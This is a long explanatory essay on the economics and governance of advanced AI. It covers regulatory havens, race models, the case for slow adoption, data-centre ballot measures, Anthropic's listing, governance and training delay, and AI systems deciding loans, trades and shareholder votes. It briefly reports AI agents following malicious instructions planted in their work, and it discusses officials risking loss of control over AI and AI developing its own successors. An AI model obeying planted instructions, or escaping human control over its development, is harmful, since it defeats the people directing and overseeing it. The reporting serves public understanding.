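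There are few historical precedents. Britain tried for decades to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting many kinds of machinery. Workers and blueprints left anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country can't easily stop others from adopting a profitable technology. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can refuse one at home, because Britain never tried to do that.

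### What a late start could cost

A country that holds AGI back gives its rivals a head start. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when such a head start fades and when it grows. It is a second RAND study by the economist who compared Tool World with Agent World.

A simplified version has two gaps. Let *x* be the leader's lead in the quality of its AI, and *z* its lead in how widely its firms use AI. Imitation erodes each lead at a rate *e*. Each lead also feeds the other at a rate *b*, because firms make more use of better AI, and wider use produces experience that improves it:

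change in *x* per year = *bz* − *ex*

change in *z* per year = *bx* − *ez*.

If the two leads start out equal, both grow at the rate *b* − *e*. With *e* at 20% and *b* at 10%, both leads shrink by 10% a year and the follower catches up. If *b* is 30% instead, they grow by 10% a year, however small they were at the start. The full model adds hardware, which a richer economy can buy faster, and lets better AI speed up AI research directly.

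Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for the unknowns. The follower caught up, or was on course to, in about 20% of them. The table shows how often the leader instead became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

| Leader's head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
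| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Efficient capital markets make a late start riskier in every row, because money reaches the more productive economy sooner. Most of the risk is already present with a three-month delay, and waiting two years instead adds only 16 to 20 percentage points.

Sytsma had little data and drew the values from deliberately wide ranges, so the percentages are not forecasts. In 96% of the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, better AI directly accelerated AI research, so the result depends mainly on whether that happens. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and never escapes control, so it leaves out a main reason for regulating AI and any benefit from going slowly.

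Sytsma also tested whether the follower could hold the leader back, for example by restricting its supply of chips, once the leader was five times as rich. The toughest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where AI research did not accelerate, though there were only about 80 such cases. When AI research did accelerate, they prevented it in 12% of cases, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier. Countries that wanted to restrain a haven would therefore have to start while it still looked harmless.

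### What a haven would need from other countries

A small haven would be easy to restrain at first, because it would depend on larger countries for chips. TSMC can make the most advanced chips only with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States controls many chip exports. The UAE needs American permission even for the chips in its present data centres. In November 2025, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to the Emirati company G42, but an economy run by machines would need millions.

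Energy would be less of a problem at first for a country like the UAE, which has oil, gas and a sunny desert. Ten million chips of the H100's generation would draw at least 10 gigawatts, about half of the UAE's current average use. But if electricity use rose in step with a hundredfold rise in income, the country would need more than half of the electricity the world uses today, and the solar farms to supply it would cover more than the country's territory. Shulman expects the machine economy to spread to trading partners and the oceans, but the partners would have to agree.

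The haven would also need customers. The United States, China and the European Union produce about 60% of the world's output and could tax or ban what the haven sells. Such taxes or bans would hurt most in the early years, when the haven had to pay for imported chips. Later its factories could sell mainly to one another. A ban would be harder to enforce on services than on goods, since a French company could have its accounts done by an AI in Dubai without anything passing through customs.

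Finally, a haven would need someone to protect it. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990, and Kuwait needed an American-led coalition to regain its independence. Stronger countries would have a reason to act against a haven before it achieved military dominance. Wiblin suggested in the interview that one bloc might regard another's sudden advance as almost a hostile act.

A small country could therefore become a haven only if a large one supported or at least tolerated it. One supporter might be enough if it could supply chips and protection. The large country could also permit the industries at home. Shulman's argument is strongest when the country that permits them is the United States or China, and it then depends on whether the two could agree to prohibit them.

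### Could the great powers agree to slow down?

Shulman accepts that such an agreement could slow growth significantly. Even someone who wanted fast growth, he says, might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month, because political institutions could not keep up with the faster one. He compares monthly doubling to electing a British prime minister in 1800 and having no chance to vote again until the Industrial Revolution was over. But he doubts that governments would slow growth drastically, especially once voters knew that further growth would soon bring cures for diseases that were killing people. Concern for safety could also push a government to go faster if it feared a reckless rival more than an accident at home.

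Suppose two countries have promised each other to pause. Either could break the promise and win a lead worth 100, but with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe that would lose it 500. Cheating would gain it 100 − 50 = 50 on average. If the lead were worth only 40, cheating would lose it 10 on average, so both countries would have reason to keep their word.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds this pattern in a fuller model, where a joint pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, and harder when both countries are sure that superintelligence is possible. Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of rival AI companies, the longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before the other responds. Inspections would therefore help even if nobody punished cheating, because they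 would reduce the lead a company could gain by it.

These models assume that each side weighs its chances calmly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment tested volunteers in a game, not governments, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

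### The economic case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that slow adoption can produce the most value on average, at least for a society without rivals. It therefore isn't always the reluctant sacrifice for safety that it has looked like so far.

In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A sector that has already switched may then be unable to go back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots after learning that they harm pupils. A disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable.

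Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will happen at some point. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each quiet year is mildly good news. After *t* quiet years, the odds that a disaster is still to come are

odds = 0.25 × *e*⁻ᵗᐟ²⁰,

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.

A sector should switch when the extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster arrives that year, times the one-in-two chance of being trapped, times the value of what the sector would then lose for good. The table follows one sector in which the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. In a disaster, the new technology would do damage equal to three times its output. The last two columns are percentages of what the sector would produce with the old technology.

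| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Extra output from switching | Expected loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| 20 | 8% | 13% | 44% |
| 40 | 3% | 27% | 19% |

This sector should wait about 35 years. The safer a sector is, the earlier it should switch, and the whole economy takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the economy should take almost 60 years, because a better technology would also do more damage in a disaster, and its benefits lie so far in the future that a delay of a few decades sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is small compared with the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

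The model works only if the new technology improves more slowly than the rate at which society discounts the future, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. It therefore can't be used to decide how fast to adopt an AGI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year. As the rate of improvement approaches 4%, the best level of adoption falls to almost nothing. A planner who cares that much about the distant future loses little by waiting, but people who expect to die within 60 years may be less patient.

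A more robust result is that companies adopt too early when they don't bear all of the damage. If firms in the sector above bore 58% of the damage, they would switch after about 27 years instead of 35. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation written by AI could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to switch when it should be among the last. A uniform tax would delay every sector without changing the order. Governments could do better with a separate tax for each sector, or by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it had a longer safety record. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as support for the European Union's approach, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI.

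They assume that society learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if people discover harm through actual use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. Epic's sepsis tool is an example, since its faults became apparent when it was used in hospitals.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator limit how much a company may expand a technology in each period, based on the latest evidence. For example, a regulator might let an AI doctor into 10 hospitals this year and, if all goes well, 50 next year.

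The cap works even though the company probably knows more about its product than the regulator does. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and the regulator is better off too. If it wants to go faster, the cap stops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much risk it is willing to take. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, only the cap never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. They are not sure that AI needs such a limit yet, and they leave open who would set and enforce it.

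Neither model includes a rival country. A speed limit would probably survive competition better than a ban, because a country gives up much less growth to keep it. Suppose three countries start with economies of the same size. One grows at 30% a year, one has a speed limit and grows at 20%, and one has a ban and grows at 2%. After ten years, the first economy is 2.2 times as large as the second and 11 times as large as the third.

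### What voters and companies are doing now

American voters have begun to oppose the data centres that AI runs in. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures involving data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there banned data centres outright, and four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, enough to power roughly 20,000 AI chips. One Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

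Opponents cite noise, water, land and strain on the electricity grid. The measures reached the ballot in places where people already cared about the issue, so the near-unanimous results exaggerate national opposition. But opposition extends beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Trapnell also notes that Sherrod Brown made the issue central to his successful campaign for US Senate in Ohio.

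A town's ban mostly moves a data centre to another town. Ohio has more than 200 data centres, and developers still have plenty of sites outside the nine towns with bans. A state ban would be harder to avoid, and if many states passed one, developers would have to go abroad or pay for much more remote sites. Even then, people in those states could keep using AI, because a chatbot's answers can come from a data centre a thousand miles away.

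The European Union can regulate the AI itself. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could probably absorb the maximum fine of €1.5 billion, but losing a market of 450 million people would do more damage. Such a dispute might end as one did in Italy in 2023, when the privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Within a month, OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check and restored the service.

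Competition works against regulation and political opposition, even when the rival is a country that Washington distrusts. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company's customer service relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. A few weeks earlier, US government testers had warned that AI agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

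Airbnb broke no law, so its choice shows that a warning carries little weight against a lower price, but it doesn't show how firms would respond to a ban. A ban would be hard to enforce, though, because an inspector would have to examine a company's software to find an open-weight model running on a private server. The government could more easily keep such models out of its own offices and the work its suppliers do under contract.

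### Self-driving cars and state law

Self-driving cars show what can happen when a capable AI needs a permit. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for the state's permit. Arizona's governor invited Uber, which trucked the cars there the next day. Arizona had become a small regulatory haven, but California did not relax its rules, and Uber applied for the permit and got it within three months. In March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the same governor suspended the company's tests.

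Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, later reached San Francisco against the city's wishes. In August 2023, a state commission let two companies, Waymo and Cruise, charge for rides at any hour, although the city's fire chief complained that the cars got in the way of emergency crews. Two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors, its main owner, stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the business. Waymo operated under the same rules and passed 250,000 paid rides a week in 2025.

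Elsewhere, the rules depended on which level of government made them. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017, so Waymo could open in Austin without the city's permission. In New York, state law still required a person behind the wheel when the city let Waymo test eight cars in 2025. Opposition therefore slowed the spread of robotaxis but did not stop it. It was most effective after an accident and in states where companies had to get an existing law changed. Competition from Texas did not force New York to hurry, because robotaxis in Austin do not take passengers from taxis in Manhattan.

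### Why opposition beat nuclear power but not Uber

Opponents of nuclear power won lasting victories in several rich countries. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch it on, and it has never run. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Germany shut its last three in April 2023. Shulman says regulators elsewhere made most new plants uncompetitive by demanding much more safety from a technology already far safer than coal. High construction costs also had other causes. Some countries have since reversed their policies, including Belgium, which repealed its 2003 law against nuclear power in 2025.

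In October 2010, soon after Uber started, San Francisco and California officials ordered the company, then called UberCab, to stop operating. It dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. When California wrote rules for ride-sharing apps in 2013, many people were already using them, and the rules made the apps legal. In 2015, New York's mayor proposed a limit on the number of cars, and Uber used its app to turn its customers against him. The city dropped the proposal and did not impose a limit until 2018, when the apps already had several times as many cars as the taxi companies. But Uber left Denmark in 2017 after a new law required its cars to have taxi meters and seat sensors.

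Uber and nuclear power both had determined opponents. A New York taxi licence had sold for more than $1 million, so licence owners had as much reason to fight Uber as people living near a reactor had to fight nuclear power. But passengers benefited from Uber on their first ride and could complain if the city took it away. A nuclear power station takes years to build, and until it is finished it has no customers who would object to losing it.

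| Technology | Can opponents stop it locally? | Who expects to lose? | When do users gain? | Can it serve them from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, each plant needs a site and a licence | People who live nearby | After years of building | Only over the power grid |
| Uber | Not easily, the cars look like any others | Taxi drivers and licence owners | On the first ride | No |
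| Robotaxis | Yes, the cars are conspicuous and need permits | Drivers | On the first ride | No |
| AI data centres | Yes, each needs a site and a power line | People who live nearby | As soon as they use the AI | Yes |
| AGI that does office work | Not easily, it is only software | Most people with a desk job | As soon as prices fall | Yes |

Data centres match nuclear power stations in every column except the last two, so local opponents can win many votes without keeping AI out of their towns. AGI that does office work looks more like Uber. Customers would come to rely on it before legislators had agreed on a rule, and unlike Uber it could keep serving them from abroad. But many more people would lose from it. Taxi drivers were a small minority in every city that let Uber in, while office workers are a large share of voters in every rich country. They might accept a threat to their jobs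 if they expected a share of the gains, but otherwise a government could win elections by protecting them.

That protection would be expensive in any industry with foreign competitors. The firm that has to keep 70 of its 100 clerks would face a foreign rival that could replace all of its clerks and charge customers $4.2 million a year less. To save the clerks' jobs, the government would also have to keep out the rival's services or pay the firm the difference. A hospital that has to employ human nurses has no such rival, because a robot in another country can't change its patients' dressings. A law that reserves nursing for people could therefore last decades longer than one that protects clerks, and the pressure to repeal it would have to come from patients and taxpayers at home.

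## Who directs AI investment now: shareholders, company charters, governments or AI

A law that reserves nursing for people limits what a hospital's owners may do with AI, but they still own the hospital. If AI changed the institutions that govern capital, owners could lose control altogether, to a few insiders, a government or the AI systems themselves. AI developers are a good place to look for early signs of this. One of them, Anthropic, has just sold shares to the public on terms that give the buyers very little say in how the company is run.

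### What Anthropic's new shareholders bought

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, in the largest share sale ever. Investors paid $81 billion for 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares itself, so it received some $79 billion before fees, and existing holders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Demand was strong, and the company sold more shares at a higher price than it had first offered, which was 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

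The buyers got about 5% of the company and no realistic chance of outvoting its founders. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Owners of ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they have. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the founders some of those votes too.

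Founders kept control this way long before AI companies did. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors who have earned such returns with weak voting rights have little reason to insist on stronger ones.

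### Who could stop a release?

Anthropic's charter is more unusual in what it requires of directors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law, which governs the company, protects directors who give up profit for such a purpose, provided they are well informed, have no personal interest in the decision and reach a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could accept. But only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so the charter gives the public no way to make them put safety first.

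A second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors. The trust owns a special share with no claim on profits, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Four of the five seats are filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trustees look like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

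| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | Cast up to 49.9% of the votes on most matters | The founders can outvote them |
| The seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of those votes through one share | The share lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of the directors | The founders and employees together can overrule it |
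| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether a model is safe enough to develop or release | The board and the trust must also approve in some cases |

The last row matters most from day to day. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's AI adds little to the risk other companies already create. Otherwise the two executives decide. Trustees who disagreed could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but by then the model might already be in use.

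Outside shareholders would find it hard to make the trust do its job. To enforce the trust agreement in court, they need at least 10% of the relevant votes, which they must hold for a year beforehand and throughout the case. All the buyers in the November share sale together own only about 5% of the company. Sharma points out that shareholders still have other legal remedies, and that the trustees, the founders and the company can also enforce the agreement. However, an outside shareholder might want to restrain most of these parties.

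This departs from shareholder control, but power has gone to a few named people under ordinary company law. Courts still enforce the charter, and shareholders are still entitled to part of any profit.

### The delay of November 30

Before the sale, Anthropic warned investors that safety precautions might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue growth, and that directors' wider duties might lower the value of the shares. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to make the model's weights harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

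On November 30, eleven days after the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

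Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the next training run will start with those improvements.

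Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any company could use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The table shows how long such waits would delay three milestones. The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland, and the third comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

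| Length of wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the first two columns) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

A wait can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. But the delays do not add up in full, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the agreement between the columns is not independent confirmation. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", while a 60-day wait would provide about four months.

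Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but the rise is a poor measure of how the delay affected the company's value. If all of Anthropic's future earnings arrived six weeks late, the company would be worth only 1.1% less at a 10% cost of capital. The prospectus may also have described part of the delay, in which case investors had known about it for days. Some investors may have liked the promise of better security, and the price of a newly listed share can move by several percent for no clear reason.

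Investors had reacted differently in September, when Amodei first called on the whole industry to slow down. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that AI-related shares fell around the world on the next trading day. An industry-wide slowdown would reduce orders for chips and data centres, while a six-week delay at one developer hardly affects those orders. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Randall, thought investors would worry only if the companies actually stopped buying computing power and training models.

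### Would restraint survive a missed revenue target?

Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs what a 90-day delay would cost, including the computing bills that would still be due. Anthropic could afford such a delay today. Its contracts require it to spend $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months, or about $17 billion in 90 days. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which added $79 billion. Even with no revenue, 90 days of computing bills would use about 8% of the total.

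A long pause would be much harder to afford. Anthropic's spending commitments total $900 billion, according to Ortutay. If the remaining $830 billion fell due evenly over the following five years, the company would owe $166 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. Revenue would have to rise to about two and a half times that rate just to pay for computing the company has already ordered. Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, but Mowshowitz attributes the loss to a revaluation of notes as the share price rose. He finds that the business brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

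Losing ground to rivals could cost Anthropic more than the delay. At the company's first-day value, the 1.1% loss from a six-week delay would be about $19 billion. If a rival used those six weeks to take 5% of Anthropic's future profits permanently, the loss would be about $88 billion. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want rules that also bind its competitors. Amodei asks for a law that would let the government block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out most steps towards a slower pace unless the whole industry took them. The November announcement went slightly further than he expected.

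Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. It has not yet had to do so while publicly listed and missing its targets. Even growth of 45% in three months disappointed some investors in October, when prediction markets on the company's value fell by about 4%.

The clearest test of a board's authority over an AI company came at OpenAI in November 2023. Its board belonged to a nonprofit, and no investor could remove the directors. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Although the dispute was not about delaying a particular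 model, Anthropic's trustees could meet the same difficulty if they dismissed a popular chief executive over a missed launch, because a board needs staff to carry out its policy.

Altman told an interviewer in September 2026 that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list now, and the company does not plan to list until at least 2027. He also agreed with Amodei that AI development needs to slow down. A private company does not have to answer to public shareholders every quarter, which might make a delay easier to defend. But OpenAI still depends on investors for new money, and it has promised its suppliers even more than Anthropic has. A few large private investors can threaten to withhold OpenAI's next funding round, while Anthropic already has its $79 billion and its shareholders cannot withdraw it.

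In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting either man set the pace of AI development. He accepts that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Amodei leads the company that is winning the race and has told investors of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants legislation, but until there is any, company executives decide how long their own pauses last.

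### Governments as owners and customers

The US government has begun to buy into technology companies but has not taken charge of them. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already awarded as grants. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. The Chinese state has sought more influence from much smaller stakes. In 2023, a state-backed fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a new director with the same name as an official of the internet regulator.

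A government can also take a share of a company's revenue without owning any of its shares. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the revenue. The government could demand this because the chips need an export licence. The licence requirement gave it more influence over where Nvidia's chips go than owning a tenth of the company would have.

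In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national investment fund that would receive half the shares of the largest AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Half of Anthropic was worth about $875 billion on its first day of trading. But if the fund received ordinary Class A shares under the present charter, it could own half the company and still lose every vote to the founders' single share. The fund would then give citizens an income from AI, but not the shareholder's vote that Trammell and Ho hoped a state fund would add. Congress could write voting rights into the law, but companies would probably fight that harder than the loss of dividends.

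The sharpest conflict so far was over a government's power as a customer. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures. In June, Axios described the dispute as unresolved.

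Anthropic could afford to refuse because its contract with the department was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in one quarter of 2026. The label was a more serious threat, since large companies that sell to the military also buy Claude. Investors still valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in the year and $1.5 trillion in November. A smaller supplier that depended on military orders would have found it much harder to refuse.

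Governments have had more success when they asked for something the companies already wanted. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to do this, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps to the rest of the industry. The accord relies on cooperation, so it does not show that Washington could make a company stop a profitable line of research.

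### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors are also trying to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that wants stronger safeguards. The combined $145 million is about what the six largest builders of data centres plan to spend per hour in 2027.

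The money had mixed results in that year's primaries. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First Action spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly kept her party's nomination. In Illinois, Leading the Future and its affiliates spent more than $1 million on each of two Democratic House candidates, Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. The spending may have decided Foushee's close race, but nobody can tell how she would have done without it.

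Ohio's experience suggests that an unpopular industry cannot keep a critic out of office for good by spending heavily. In 2024, a political group funded by the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, and he lost. The founders of Leading the Future modelled it on that group. Two years later, Brown won with a campaign against data centres, though other things had also changed, including which party held the presidency.

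Railway and oil companies funded political campaigns long before AI companies did. AI companies could use such spending to weaken the laws that govern them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but people choose which candidates to fund and approve the payments. An AI system that determined where capital went by its own judgement would be new.

### Where AI systems already make the decision

Automation has gone furthest in consumer lending. Upstart, an American company that arranges personal loans for banks and investment funds, says its software handles more than 90% of these loans from application to approval with no human involvement. In China, the online bank MYbank advertises small business loans that take three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no staff involved.

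People still set the terms on which these programs work. The banks and funds that supply the money decide how much risk to take and can stop lending. American law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, whether a person or a program turned them down. In 2023, the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score falls under legal limits on automated decisions if a lender relies on it heavily. The programs only estimate who will repay. Lenders have used statistical scores for this for decades, and better scores do not change who decides what the loans are for.

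Investment funds give AI more authority. In 2024, the American investment firm Bridgewater, which managed over $100 billion, started a fund of about $2 billion in which machine learning makes most of the decisions and employees supervise. General-purpose chatbots have also traded by themselves, though with small sums. In a public contest in the autumn of 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Alibaba's model gained 22% and OpenAI's lost more than 60%. Two weeks of trading in such a volatile market can't show which model was better, but all six could choose trades and place orders without human approval.

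AI comes closest to corporate control through shareholder voting. Large fund managers vote on behalf of millions of savers and have long paid firms called proxy advisers to recommend how to vote. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using these firms for American companies. Its own AI platform now analyses information from more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommends votes to its portfolio managers, who make the final decision.

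The value of that final say depends on how often the managers use it. If each meeting has ten proposals, they have 30,000 votes to cast a year. Spending five minutes on each would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and most American companies hold their meetings in the same few months of spring. A large firm can afford that, but much of the software's purpose is to avoid it. Shulman expected people to approve whatever their AI advisers proposed, and a record of near-total agreement would look the same whether the advice was excellent or nobody had read it. The firm could test whether managers were checking the advice by inserting some plainly bad recommendations and counting how many they caught.

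Delaware law requires every company director to be a human being, so an AI cannot sit on Anthropic's board. Directors can still choose to give an AI a veto over their decisions. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The program had no legal standing as a director, but the human partners agreed not to make an investment unless it approved. They could end this arrangement at any time.

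AI may first direct very large sums inside the companies that build it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI models develop their successors, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Whoever decides which experiments to run and which model to train also decides how to use much of that $70 billion of computing. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, that it may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. Under Anthropic's trial, people will have 14 days with a much more capable model before it starts to help develop the next one.
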